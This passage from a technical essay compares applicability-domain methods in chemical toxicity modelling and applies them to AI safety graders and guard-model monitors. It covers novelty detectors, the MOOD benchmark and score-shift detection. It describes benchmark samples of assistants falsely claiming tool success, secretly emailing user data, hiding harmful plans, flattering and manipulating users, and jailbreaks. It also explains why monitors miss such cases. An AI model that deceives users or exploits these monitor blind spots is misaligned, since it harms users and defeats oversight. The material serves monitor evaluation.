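| First compound | 0.52, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.59 | (0.59 − 0.40)/0.08 = 2.4 | Outside |
| Second compound | 0.41, 0.47, 0.53 | 0.47 | (0.47 − 0.40)/0.08 = 0.9 | Inside |

The boundary is at about 0.53. Tetko and colleagues describe an older version of the method that puts it at the mean plus half a standard deviation, or 0.44, so both compounds would be outside. If the distances follow a normal distribution, about 31% of the training compounds are also further than 0.44 from their own neighbours. Neither threshold comes from a measured error rate, so a developer still has to test the model's accuracy on each side of the boundary.

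The method's results also depend on how varied the training set is. In a very varied set, the training compounds are far from each other, so a new compound can be far from all of them and still count as inside the domain. Hosni and colleagues found that 2% to 4% of later compounds were outside the domain for the varied Tox21 collection, compared with 57% to 96% for another group of data sets with less varied compounds.

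Another problem is that a fingerprint gives every structural feature the same weight. The Pistoia Alliance's *DS10*, a note on how to express a model's domain, warns that molecules often have hundreds or thousands of features, but only a few help predict the property. Two molecules may be close because they share a large, harmless skeleton, even though they differ in the one group that affects the property.

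Some current models use a different version of the rule. The mutagenicity models in *From QSAR to deep learning* (2026) require a minimum number of training compounds to be sufficiently similar to the new compound. For the neighbour-based model, this minimum is the number of neighbours the model uses. This prevents a single close match from making up for several distant ones.

### Density and known fragments

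Density methods measure how crowded the training set is around the new compound. Sahigara and colleagues placed a bell-shaped curve on every training compound and added up the curves' heights at the new compound's position. If the total was below a chosen percentile of the totals for the training compounds, the new compound was outside the domain. This method can exclude holes in the training set and follow an irregular outline, but the developer has to choose the width of the curves. Curves that are too narrow put each training compound in its own separate region, and curves that are too wide cover the holes.

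The density of training compounds in a region does not alone show whether the model predicts well there. The model may get the effects of many compounds in a dense region wrong, or predict well from only a few compounds where the relationship between structure and effect is simple. *A novel applicability domain technique for mapping predictive reliability* (Aniceto, Freitas and colleagues, 2016) therefore combines local density with local reliability.

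A fragment check breaks the new molecule into small structural pieces and looks for any that the training set doesn't contain. One of the groups in Tetko and colleagues' study also recorded how many copies of each fragment in its model the training molecules contained. If a new molecule had more or fewer copies of a fragment than any training molecule, the group treated its distance from the training set as infinite.

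This check is easy to explain to a user. For example, it might reject a molecule because the model's training data contained no boronic acids. But it can also reject a molecule for an unfamiliar piece that has no effect on toxicity, and it fails to flag molecules whose familiar pieces are arranged in an unfamiliar way, as with the reactive esters.

All these methods need access to the training set, and some models don't have one. Derek, for example, is a program that predicts toxicity by applying rules written by experts. For such cases, the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the establishment of the residue definition for dietary risk assessment* (2016) suggests checking the supporting information behind the prediction, such as the proposed mechanism. When a program gives no information about its domain, the guidance suggests looking at its predictions for similar substances with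 known results. The second approach would also suit a language-model grader whose developer keeps the training data secret.

### The methods on the same chemicals

Sahigara and colleagues compared the methods on two models that predict how strongly a chemical accumulates in living things. Each model used five descriptors and 378 training compounds. One test set had 95 compounds chosen at random from the same source as the training compounds. The other had 108 compounds from a different source, and the table shows its results. Q² measures the accuracy of predictions for the compounds that remain inside the domain. A perfect model scores 1, and always predicting the average scores about 0.

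| Method | First model: outside | Q² of the rest | Second model: outside | Q² of the rest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No domain check | 0 | 0.616 | 0 | 0.633 |
| Descriptor ranges | 2 | 0.678 | 1 | 0.634 |
| Convex hull | 31 | 0.721 | 21 | 0.643 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the centre | 5 | 0.624 | 6 | 0.621 |
| Five nearest neighbours (Euclidean) | 13 | 0.745 | 7 | 0.656 |
| Density | 46 | 0.766 | 47 | 0.813 |

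The density method gave the best accuracy for both models, but it excluded more than 40% of the compounds. The neighbour method gave most of that improvement for the first model while excluding only 13 compounds, but it did much less for the second, so it isn't clearly the better choice in general. A few compounds had a large influence on the results. Using ranges excluded only two compounds for the first model and raised Q² by 0.06, and the researchers attribute much of the improvement from several methods to three compounds whose accumulation the model had underestimated.

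The distance from the centre did badly. In three of the four combinations of model and test set, the compounds it excluded had smaller errors than those it kept. The hull excluded many compounds for a modest gain.

The choice of threshold mattered as much as the choice of method. When the researchers used ordinary straight-line distance from the centre, the first model's domain excluded between 1 and 36 of the 108 compounds, depending on the cut-off. They concluded that no method was good enough for every case and recommended comparing the results of several. A developer who compares methods should choose one using one set of tested compounds and measure its performance on another, because the chosen method may have excluded the worst errors in the first set by chance.

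### Errors grow with distance

All of this assumes that models are less accurate on unfamiliar compounds. Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004), in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, tested this assumption on 20 sets of activity data from their company. They found two useful guides to accuracy: a molecule's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the training set, and the number of training molecules whose similarity to it exceeds a chosen threshold.

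Tetko and colleagues compared 14 distance measures on 12 models that predict toxicity to *Tetrahymena pyriformis*, a single-celled organism. The best measure was disagreement between models. For one model's training compounds, the average error was 0.19 log units (a factor of about 1.5 in the predicted concentration) where the models agreed most and 0.78 (a factor of 6) where they agreed least. A measure based on nearest neighbours separated the errors less well, with averages of 0.31 and 0.57.

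Leverage again did poorly. When the researchers sorted new compounds for a linear model by leverage, typical errors ranged only from 0.50 to 0.66 log units, compared with 0.36 to 1.2 when they sorted by the disagreement between models.

The same molecules tended to be hard for all 12 models, even though the groups had used different descriptors and algorithms. Tetko and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training compounds limited the models, and they advised laboratories to test as many different kinds of molecule as possible instead of studying one family in detail. The same advice may apply to reference sets for graders, where another hundred plain refusals would add very little.

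Sushko, Novotarskyi and colleagues (2010), in *Applicability domains for classification problems*, found a similar pattern with 30 models of the Ames test. Disagreement between models was again the best measure. They could use it to pick out a group of compounds, 30% to 60% of the total, for which the models' predictions were about 90% accurate. They estimated that laboratories reproduce each other's results at the same rate, and suggested that predictions could therefore halve the cost of testing.

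Disagreement among models can't reveal a mistake they all make. Models trained on the same data may agree on a wrong answer, as the safety graders in the last section sometimes did.

A developer who wants to relate distance to error also needs unbiased error estimates. In Tetko and colleagues' study, one group used the whole training set to select 109 descriptors from more than 1,000, then tested the model by leaving out one compound at a time. The typical error was 0.24 log units in this test but 0.51 on new compounds from the same source, because the selection had already used the compounds that the test left out. When the groups repeated the selection inside each round of testing, this gap disappeared. Of the 168 combinations of model and distance measure, the number with no significant relationship between distance and error also fell from 47 to 3.

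### Three questions about a prediction

The methods so far answer different questions, although toxicologists have called all of them applicability domain methods. In *Applicability domain*, Hanser, Barber and colleagues (2016) proposed asking three questions in order:

1. **Does the model apply to this compound?** The model may not support polymers or metals, for example. The compound's descriptors should be within range, and all its fragments should occur in the training set. The model's designer sets these limits.
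2. **Is this prediction reliable?** This depends on how close the nearest neighbours are, how good their experimental data are and how well the model predicted them in testing. The user decides how much reliability the task needs.
3. **Is the result clear enough to decide on?** The neighbours may have conflicting results, or the model may put the probability of toxicity at 52%. The user also decides how strong the evidence has to be.

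Suppose the compound with an average neighbour distance of 0.47 contains only familiar fragments, so the model applies to it. If the model wrongly predicted two of the compound's three nearest neighbours during testing, its prediction for the compound is not reliable, even though the compound is well inside the boundary. If the model predicted all three correctly but two are toxic and one is not, the prediction may be reliable but still too unclear to act on.

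Keeping these failures separate is useful because they call for different responses. A better model might solve a problem with the first question, while a problem with the third may mean that the compound is a borderline case. Developers often mix them up. *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition* (2025), a study of proteins that pump substances out of cells, labels a prediction "out-of-domain" if its probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. This rule is a sensible way to set aside unclear results, but a model can give a probability of 0.95 for a molecule unlike anything in its training set, and the rule would accept that prediction.

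### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches an interval to each prediction so that a chosen share of the intervals contain the true value. Suppose a toxicologist wants that share to be 90%. She sets aside 99 tested compounds that the model wasn't trained on, calculates the size of the model's error on each and ranks the errors. If the 90th smallest is 0.8, the interval for a new compound is the prediction plus or minus 0.8.

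As with the 99 safe conversations earlier, exchangeability makes the new compound's error equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The toxicologist doesn't have to assume that the errors follow a normal distribution or that the model is any good, though a bad model produces wide intervals.

Hosni and colleagues used a version that gives wider intervals to compounds that are harder to predict. Their model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They scaled each calibration error according to how much the trees disagreed, then reversed the scaling to get the interval for a new compound. They repeated the procedure with 20 random splits of the data and used the median upper and lower limits.

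The guarantee holds only on average over all compounds. Suppose 10% of new compounds are unusual, and the intervals contain the true value for 45% of these and 95% of the rest. Overall coverage is 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 95%, or 90%, as guaranteed. But someone who asks only about unusual compounds would find most of the intervals wrong.

Exchangeability often fails in drug and pesticide research, because chemists deliberately try new structures.

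### What happens to the intervals outside the domain

Hosni and colleagues measured how much this matters by splitting data in three ways. A random split gives a test set that resembles the training set. A time split trains the model on older compounds and tests it on newer ones, which is closer to real use. A cluster split groups similar molecules and keeps whole groups out of training, so every test molecule is at least a minimum distance from every training molecule. They used 45 public data sets and two from the agrochemical company Syngenta.

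They illustrate the effect with compounds that act on COX-2, an enzyme that many anti-inflammatory drugs block. The intervals were meant to contain 68% of the measured values:

| | Random test set | Separate cluster |
|---|---:|---:|
| R² (share of variation explained) | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Typical error (root mean square) | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Average width of intervals | 1.35 | 1.49 |
| Coverage | 69% | 61% |

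The intervals became about 10% wider on the separate cluster, reflecting some of the extra uncertainty. But the typical error grew by 26%, and coverage fell below the target. These results come from single test sets, and the size of the effect varied a lot between data sets and clusters.

The team then used the neighbour method to divide each time and cluster test set into compounds inside and outside the domain. In the cluster tests, average coverage was lower outside the domain than inside it in about 75% of cases. Average coverage inside the domain never reached 68%, but it came very close for several data sets. For Syngenta's logP measurements, the team tested four batches of newer compounds. Average coverage inside the domain was above 68% in two batches and close to 68% in a third. Outside the domain, it was below 68% in all four.

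The predictions themselves were also worse outside the domain. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, and guessing would score 50%. In the public classification data, it was above 50% in 76% of the tests inside the domain but only 46% of those outside.

The evidence for any one data set is weaker, because many of the differences were not statistically significant. After the team corrected for the number of tests, none of the differences in coverage in the public cluster tests remained significant, and only one of the four Syngenta batches showed a significant difference. The Tox21 test sets each had only 4 to 20 compounds outside the domain, too few to detect anything except a very large effect. In a minority of cases, results were better outside the domain, which Hosni and colleagues attribute to chance. Their results support using a domain check as a warning that the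 stated uncertainty may be too low. They don't show that every uncertainty estimate outside the domain is wrong, or that every one inside it is right.

### Why a stated uncertainty can't replace a domain check

The domain needs checking even when the model reports how uncertain it is. The uncertainty estimate depends on the same training data as the prediction, so both can fail on the same compound.

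The random forest can give a narrow interval for a molecule containing a chemical group that was absent from its training data. Suppose no training molecule contains a boronic acid. The fingerprint position for that group is then zero for every training molecule, so no tree can learn to split on it. The trees sort a new boronic acid by its other features alone. Their predictions may be close together, which makes the interval narrow, even though the training data contained no information about the group's effect on toxicity. A simple check for fragments absent from the training data would flag this molecule.

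Calibration doesn't solve the problem, because the calibration set contains no boronic acids either. Adding some would help. In earlier studies cited by Hosni and colleagues, replacing the calibration compounds with more recent ones or with compounds from different clusters partly restored the intended coverage, and fully restored it for some data sets. But someone has to test the new compounds first, and the next new group of chemicals may require more testing.

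A domain check can't replace the uncertainty estimate either, since predictions for two compounds inside the domain may differ greatly in certainty. Hosni and colleagues suggest using the predictions and intervals only for compounds inside the domain or, as a simplification, treating every prediction outside it as having maximum uncertainty. For a toxic-or-safe classification, the simplification would mean assigning a 50% probability of toxicity, whatever probability the model gives.

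### Activity cliffs

Every method based on similarity assumes that similar molecules have similar effects. Activity cliffs, which are pairs of nearly identical molecules with very different effects, are exceptions. A domain check does not protect against the resulting prediction errors, because a molecule in such a pair may be extremely close to the training set.

In *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models*, Luque Ruiz and Gómez-Nieto (2018) describe a molecule that had 23 molecules of the opposite class closer to it than any of its own class. The random forest and support vector machine models they trained always misclassified it, although its distance to the training set would have made it look like a safe case.

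The researchers propose finding such molecules without building a model, by comparing each molecule's neighbours of the same class with those of the opposite class. This can identify cliffs among compounds that a laboratory has already tested. An untested compound's class is unknown, so a toxicologist can only check whether its neighbours belong to different classes and, if they do, treat the prediction with caution. If all the neighbours belong to the same class, as they did for the molecule with 23 opposite neighbours, the toxicologist gets no warning.

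Text probably has many activity cliffs too. Two sets of laboratory instructions can differ only in one temperature, and it may be that only one set works. A grader that measures usability would have to give them different labels, although almost any measure of similarity would place them close together.

### Narrow domains and missing ones

A developer can usually make a model look more accurate by narrowing its domain. *Computational Approaches to Chemical Hazard Assessment* (2017) notes that this also reduces the number of uses for the model. Developers should therefore report accuracy together with coverage, which in this context means the share of new compounds that fall inside the domain. (In conformal prediction, the same word means the share of intervals that contain the true value.)

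Coverage can be very low for industrial chemicals. Tetko and colleagues estimated that one of their best toxicity models would be about as accurate as an experiment for 67% of its own training compounds, but for only 17% of the 3,182 chemicals in one industrial inventory and 10% of the 48,774 in another. The rest would need another model, an experiment or a decision that can tolerate larger errors. A company that knew only the model's average accuracy on its test sets could easily have planned to replace far too many experiments.

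Many developers still don't state a domain. Evangelista and Papa reviewed 86 models of how chemicals disrupt the thyroid hormone system, from 30 papers published between 2010 and 2024. For 32 of the models (about 37%), the developers had not explicitly defined a domain, although OECD countries had agreed on the requirement in 2004. The omission is less serious for some of these models. Four covered only polychlorinated biphenyls or closely related compounds, so a user could reasonably guess their limits. For another nine, the developers compared their training sets with collections of pesticides, cosmetics and drugs after building the models.

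Where developers did define a domain, they used leverage more than any other method. It was part of the definition for about 44% of the models, despite its poor results in both Sahigara's and Tetko's comparisons. Leverage is easy to calculate for a linear model, which may explain its popularity. A stated domain is only useful if the model is more accurate inside it than outside, and a developer can check this with tested compounds from both sides of the boundary.

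## Flagging unfamiliar cases for graders and monitors

A toxicologist can usually compare a new molecule with a known training set of a few hundred or a few thousand compounds, but the user of a safety evaluator often has no such set to inspect. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) lists the training data of the guard models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma as proprietary. Both also started as general language models already trained on vast amounts of text.

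Publishing the data would solve only part of the problem. A general model was probably trained on plenty of Swahili and insecure code, but a guard model built on it may not have learned which Swahili conversations or pieces of code to flag. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that guard models learn what to flag from their later safety training. So a case can be familiar to the underlying model and still be outside the evaluator's domain.

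Text also has no agreed descriptors. A conversation has a language, length, topic, tone and number of turns, and nobody knows in advance which of these will affect an evaluator. For instance, rewriting answers as stories affected the HarmBench grader far more than rewriting them as lists.

A model's internal activations can serve as descriptors, but they may not distinguish unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their distance from the training images. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the classifier to tell dogs from cats. In larger classifiers, using only the most relevant directions in the activations raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But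 finding those directions required examples of the new images, and the directions that helped detect one kind of new image made detection of other kinds worse. These results are for images, but the same problem probably affects text.

### A written list of tested conditions

The simplest practical answer is to write down the conditions under which the team has tested the evaluator and treat everything else as unfamiliar. For the company's malware monitor, part of the list might look like this:

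| Condition | Tested | How to check a new case |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English and French | Language-identification program |
| Length | Up to 20,000 tokens | Token count |
| Assistant | Versions 4 and 5 | Version number in the log |
| Format | Up to ten turns, no tool calls | Structure of the conversation |
| Monitor's settings | One template, a limit of 500 output tokens | Configuration file |
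| Style of request | Plain requests, no fiction | No reliable automatic check |

Settings belong on the list because a small change can disable an evaluator. Leong asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score 100 prompts for risk. They returned valid scores for at least 99 of the prompts with a limit of 500 tokens, but returned no scores with a limit of 16 because they used all the tokens on hidden reasoning.

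A list like this takes little work, and anyone can understand why it excludes a case. But like descriptor ranges in toxicology, it can admit a case that meets each condition separately in a combination nobody has tested. A French conversation of 20,000 tokens would be inside this domain even if all the French test cases were short. The list also doesn't catch differences that the team didn't think of.

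### A computed novelty score

A novelty score measures how different a new case is from a reference collection. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Sangfor uses with its guard model. A separate model turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The novelty score is the average distance from the conversation to the ten nearest training examples, much like the neighbour method for molecules.

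To set the threshold, the team scores each training example against the rest and uses the 99th percentile of those scores. A program clusters the conversations above the threshold, and once a cluster has at least 30 conversations, security staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in use, or noise. The team recalculates the threshold whenever it retrains the guard model, so a category that the model has learned no longer counts as new.

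Waiting for 30 similar cases spares the staff from reading every odd conversation, but a single dangerous one gets no attention. Sangfor uses the score only to find new harmful topics, and it still learns of most of those through customers. It relies on customers, its own testers and published research to find new jailbreak techniques, because it considers automatic detection too unreliable.

Sangfor can do this because it has its own training data. A team that uses someone else's evaluator can instead measure distance from its own reference set. That may even be better, since the team has measured the evaluator's reliability on that set.

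### The MOOD benchmark

To test whether a novelty score improves a monitor, researchers need failures that the monitor has never seen. These are hard to find for existing guard models, because developers keep adding known failures to the training data. Feng and colleagues instead trained their own monitors on a restricted dataset and held back seven known kinds of failure. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

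The guard models' training set contains 85,164 conversations. The team took prompts from a public dataset, had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and used another model's harm scores to sort the conversations into safe and unsafe.

In four of the seven test sets, the prompts are of a new kind:

- Jailbreaks, such as requests in code.
- False claims about tools. In one example, a tool returns an error and the assistant tells the user that it has created the playlist.
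- Hidden tool calls. Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant first emails the user's data to someone without mentioning it.
- Insecure code, in answer to ordinary programming questions.

In the other three, the prompts resemble those in the training set and only the answers are new. In these answers, the assistant schemes (its visible reasoning reveals a harmful plan that it means to hide), flatters the user to an extreme degree, or tries to control the user by encouraging harmful behaviour.

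The team used a language model to check that these features were rare in the training data. The model found controlling answers in 7.8% of a sample and each of the other features in at most 2.9%, and the team attributes most of these matches to the model's mistakes. The test conversations overlap with the training data in length and reading difficulty, so a check on those two descriptors would not separate them.

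For every monitor, the team set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22.

### Two detectors and a weighted sum

The first detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, the close relative of leverage that did poorly on molecules. Let *a* be the list of activations in the guard model's last layer at the last token of a conversation. If *μ* is the average of these lists over the safe training conversations and *Σ* their covariance matrix, the distance is

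$$D(x) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

The second detector uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The team fine-tuned a model on the safe training conversations. For a conversation of *T* tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 10, perplexity is 10.

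A novelty score alone doesn't show whether a conversation is harmful, so the team added it to the guard model's score:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\,S_{\text{novelty}}(x)$$

The weight *λ* also puts the two scores on a comparable scale, since Mahalanobis distances are typically between 50 and 100 and the guard model's scores are much smaller. The team chose the largest *λ* that did not reduce recall on familiar failures, so it didn't use the seven new kinds of failure to set the weight. When it used both detectors, it first averaged their normalised scores.

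### Recall on unseen failures

These are the results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google:

| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
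| Control of the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The paper reports average recall of 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both detectors. Those averages include the familiar failures, so they overstate recall on unseen failures. The last row excludes the familiar failures.

The guard model therefore missed more than two-thirds of the unseen failures on average, despite catching nine in ten familiar ones. The detectors helped with jailbreaks, scheming and flattery, but these monitors caught hardly any of the insecure code or deception about tools.

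Averaging over tokens explains part of this. Suppose a model gives 490 of a conversation's 500 tokens a probability of 1 in 10 and the other ten a probability of 1 in 1,000. The ten surprising tokens raise perplexity only from 10 to about 11. A false claim that a tool worked may take up just a few words, while extreme flattery runs through the whole answer.

The Mahalanobis detector added less in the largest guard model because that model's activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and flattering and controlling answers lay near the same line. As with the cats and dogs, a model trained to separate safe from unsafe may not represent other differences clearly.

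Training five guard models and using the highest score gave an average recall of 29.5% on the unseen failures, slightly worse than using one model. In toxicology, disagreement between models was the best indicator of errors, but those models used different descriptors and algorithms. The five guard models gave highly correlated scores, a problem also seen in grader panels that share errors.

### Larger models and more varied training data

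Larger guard models caught more of the unseen failures, but the gains were modest. The table gives average recall on the seven unseen kinds, again without the familiar failures:

| Base model | Guard model alone | With both detectors | Guard model trained on the six other kinds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
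| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.9% |

With both detectors, the smallest Qwen model slightly outperformed a guard model about 20 times its size that had neither. The largest Gemma model (27B) gained almost nothing from the detectors and did worse than the 9B model did with them. Feng and colleagues suspect that the 27B model needed different training settings.

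The last column comes from an experiment on varied training data. For each kind of failure, the team trained a guard model on the original training set plus the six other kinds. For all six base models, this raised average recall on the held-out kind more than the detectors did. Part of the gain comes from similarity between the test sets, since two of them involve deception about tools.

To separate the effects of variety and similarity, the team also trained six guard models, each with only one additional kind, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. For Gemma 2 9B, a single model trained on all six kinds caught 81.6% of the scheming, while the six models together caught 58.4%. The single model did about as well as the six on flattery and worse on jailbreaks. The team concluded that variety alone is not a dependable solution.

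This comparison somewhat favors the six separate models, because each flags 1% of familiar safe conversations and together they could flag up to 6%. Training on many kinds of failure may therefore help more than the team concluded. Still, the single Gemma 2 9B model caught only 1.9% of the insecure code, so a developer can't assume that such training will cover a new kind of failure.

### Harmless conversations that look unfamiliar

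To measure false alarms on unfamiliar material, the team machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. The monitor flagged 10.9% with the perplexity detector, 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector, and 97.8% with both.

The guard model had judged every one of these unfamiliar conversations correctly. On the tool-call sets, by contrast, the combined monitor missed nearly all the failures, and their novelty scores were too low to help. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) makes the general point that detecting novelty and detecting errors are separate problems, because a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones.

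Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector reduced false alarms on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%. Average recall, which includes familiar failures, stayed at 44.8%. Presumably the 20 examples widened the fitted distribution in the direction that separates Swahili from English. If so, harmful Swahili conversations would also look more familiar to the detector, but the benchmark doesn't include any to test this. The fix also requires someone to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless, then do the same for the next unfamiliar language.

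In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with different models and data. For each of six language models, they fitted novelty detectors to about 206,000 examples, all of them safe. The Mahalanobis distance looked promising at first, separating unsafe from safe material with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91, although a classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples reached at least 0.97.

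They then added two new kinds of harmless text to the test. One of their own detectors, which measures distance from the nearest cluster of safe examples, had AUROCs ranging from 0.265 to 0.750 across the six models. For three models it was below 0.5, so harmless cases tended to look more anomalous than unsafe ones. Adjusting the scores within each cluster, using labelled samples of 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, raised AUROC above 0.96 for every model. As with Swahili, a few examples helped a lot, but they came from the same sources as the test data.

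### Whether the comparison in MOOD is fair

MOOD holds false alarms equal only on familiar safe conversations. Real traffic also includes unfamiliar safe conversations, which a novelty detector tends to flag.

Suppose 1% of safe conversations are as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones. The monitor with both detectors would flag 97.8% of these and 1% of the rest, for an overall false positive rate of about 2%. If the guard model alone could also flag 2% of safe conversations, its average recall would rise from 38.8% to 44.1%. In the same set of results, the monitor with both detectors has an average recall of 44.8% at the original threshold. (The main results give 45.7%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Both averages include familiar failures. The combined monitor's advantage would therefore shrink from 6 percentage points to 0.7.

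The conclusion depends on the traffic and the threshold. If unfamiliar safe conversations make up less than 1% of traffic, or differ less from familiar ones than a new language does, adding the detectors still improves on the guard model alone. At a 2% false positive rate on familiar conversations, adding only the Mahalanobis detector raised average recall to 56.3%, 12 points above the guard model. A company should therefore compare monitors on a sample of its own traffic, at the same total number of false alarms.

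Some of the jailbreak results may also reflect detection of novelty rather than harm. In one example from the paper, a coded request for ways to sabotage an aeroplane's navigation system gets an answer that only describes how such systems normally work. The strange prompt makes the conversation easy to flag, but many raters would call the answer safe. The team checked the jailbreak set for prompt features such as encoding, but didn't test whether the answers were harmful. Testing on harmless coded requests would help show how much of the jump from 46.3% to 70.0% comes from better detection of harm.

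The choice of activations is another reason for caution. The team tried six ways of calculating the Mahalanobis distance for Gemma 2 9B and reported their recall on the same seven kinds of failure. The best, which uses the guard model's activations at the last token, averaged 38.1%. The other five averaged 32% to 33%, hardly better than the guard model alone. The chosen method improved recall for all six base models, so the gain isn't just luck with one model, but a new set of failures might favour a different method.

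### Detecting a change in the whole stream

A team can also look for changes in traffic as a whole, which may be visible even when no single conversation stands out. Leong tested a detector that compares a classifier's latest scores with scores from an earlier, normal period. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D = \max_s \left|F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{reference}}(s)\right|$$

Here *F*(*s*) is the share of scores at or below *s*. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 0.2, then *D* is at least 0.3. The detector raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a threshold calculated from streams without a change.

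The study used four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish or public jailbreak prompts. The study included 800 runs, with 20 random repetitions and windows of 100 or 200 scores.

In 86.8% of the runs, the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change set off none. Every stream with a change eventually set off an alarm, so the remaining runs failed because of false alarms. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, so about 40 of the latest 100 scores came from the new material. The delay also varied with the classifier and material, from about 24 prompts for one classifier on public jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard 3 on Singlish.

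Those delays apply to a sudden and complete change. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, the new material had to make up about 20% of traffic before the detector detected it in at least 80% of streams. An alternative called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect new material at 4% of traffic after about 930 prompts. But on mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM raised false alarms on every stream in one run and was almost unaffected in another.

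Mixed traffic also increased the main detector's false alarms. When Leong combined ordinary requests with code, creative writing and longer conversations, the share of harmless streams with a false alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalculating the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The test used only one classifier and left out harmless prompts that it had scored as unsafe, among them 62% of the creative-writing prompts. Including these prompts could have made the problem worse.

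These rates apply to whole streams rather than single prompts. In the main experiment, 2% to 9.5% of harmless 500-prompt streams set off an alarm, depending on the classifier. A service with 100,000 conversations a day handles the equivalent of 200 such streams, so it could expect roughly 4 to 19 false alarms a day.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

The shift-detection study is limited mainly because it measures changes in scores, which can happen without any fall in accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the earlier ones were harmless, so even a perfect classifier would score the two sets very differently and set off the alarm immediately.

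For one of the five kinds of new material, Leong hid harmful passages in long harmless texts, but the test program kept only the first 1,000 characters. As a result, the classifiers received no harmful text in 200 of the 300 cases. The detector still correctly signalled a change in 143 of 160 runs, but those alarms aren't evidence that the classifiers were making mistakes. Conversely, if a classifier gives a new kind of harmful request the same low scores as harmless ones, its accuracy falls but the distribution of scores may not change.

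Better statistics can't fully solve this. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that labelled old data and unlabelled new data aren't enough to determine a classifier's accuracy on the new data without assumptions about what changed. The correct answers for the same new inputs could differ, and the classifier's error rate would differ with them.

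Suppose a monitor flags every conversation that mentions malware. Last month, 100 of 1,000 conversations mentioned it and 50 of those were unsafe, while the other 900 conversations were all safe. Precision was 50% and accuracy 95%. This month, 200 of 1,000 conversations mention malware. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Unsafe conversations | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
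| Malware comes up more often, and half the mentions are still unsafe | 100 | 50% | 90% |
| More people want malware, and safe users mention it as often as before | 156 | 78% | 96% |
| A news story has led to 100 more harmless questions | 50 | 25% | 85% |

The monitor's scores are the same in all three cases, so the company can't tell from them whether accuracy has risen or fallen. Sometimes the correct answers change even though the conversations don't, for example when the company adopts a stricter policy, and no analysis of the conversations alone could detect that change.

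A team willing to make assumptions can still use unlabelled data to estimate a classifier's error rate. Garg and colleagues use labelled old data to choose a confidence threshold. If the classifier was wrong on 10% of the old cases, they set the threshold so that 10% of those cases fall below it. If 18% of the new cases fall below the same threshold, they estimate an error rate of 18% on the new cases. Across a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But the method assumes that the relationship between confidence and error stays roughly the same, and it must fail for some changes in the data.

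Conformal prediction has a similar limit. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that unlabelled new data can't support useful guarantees for each separate class, such as safe or unsafe, if the inputs and their correct labels can both change without restriction.

Someone at the company has to read some of the 200 flagged conversations to choose between the three explanations in the table. A random sample of 30 would usually be enough to distinguish a precision of 25% from one of 78%.

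## Deciding what to do with a case outside the domain

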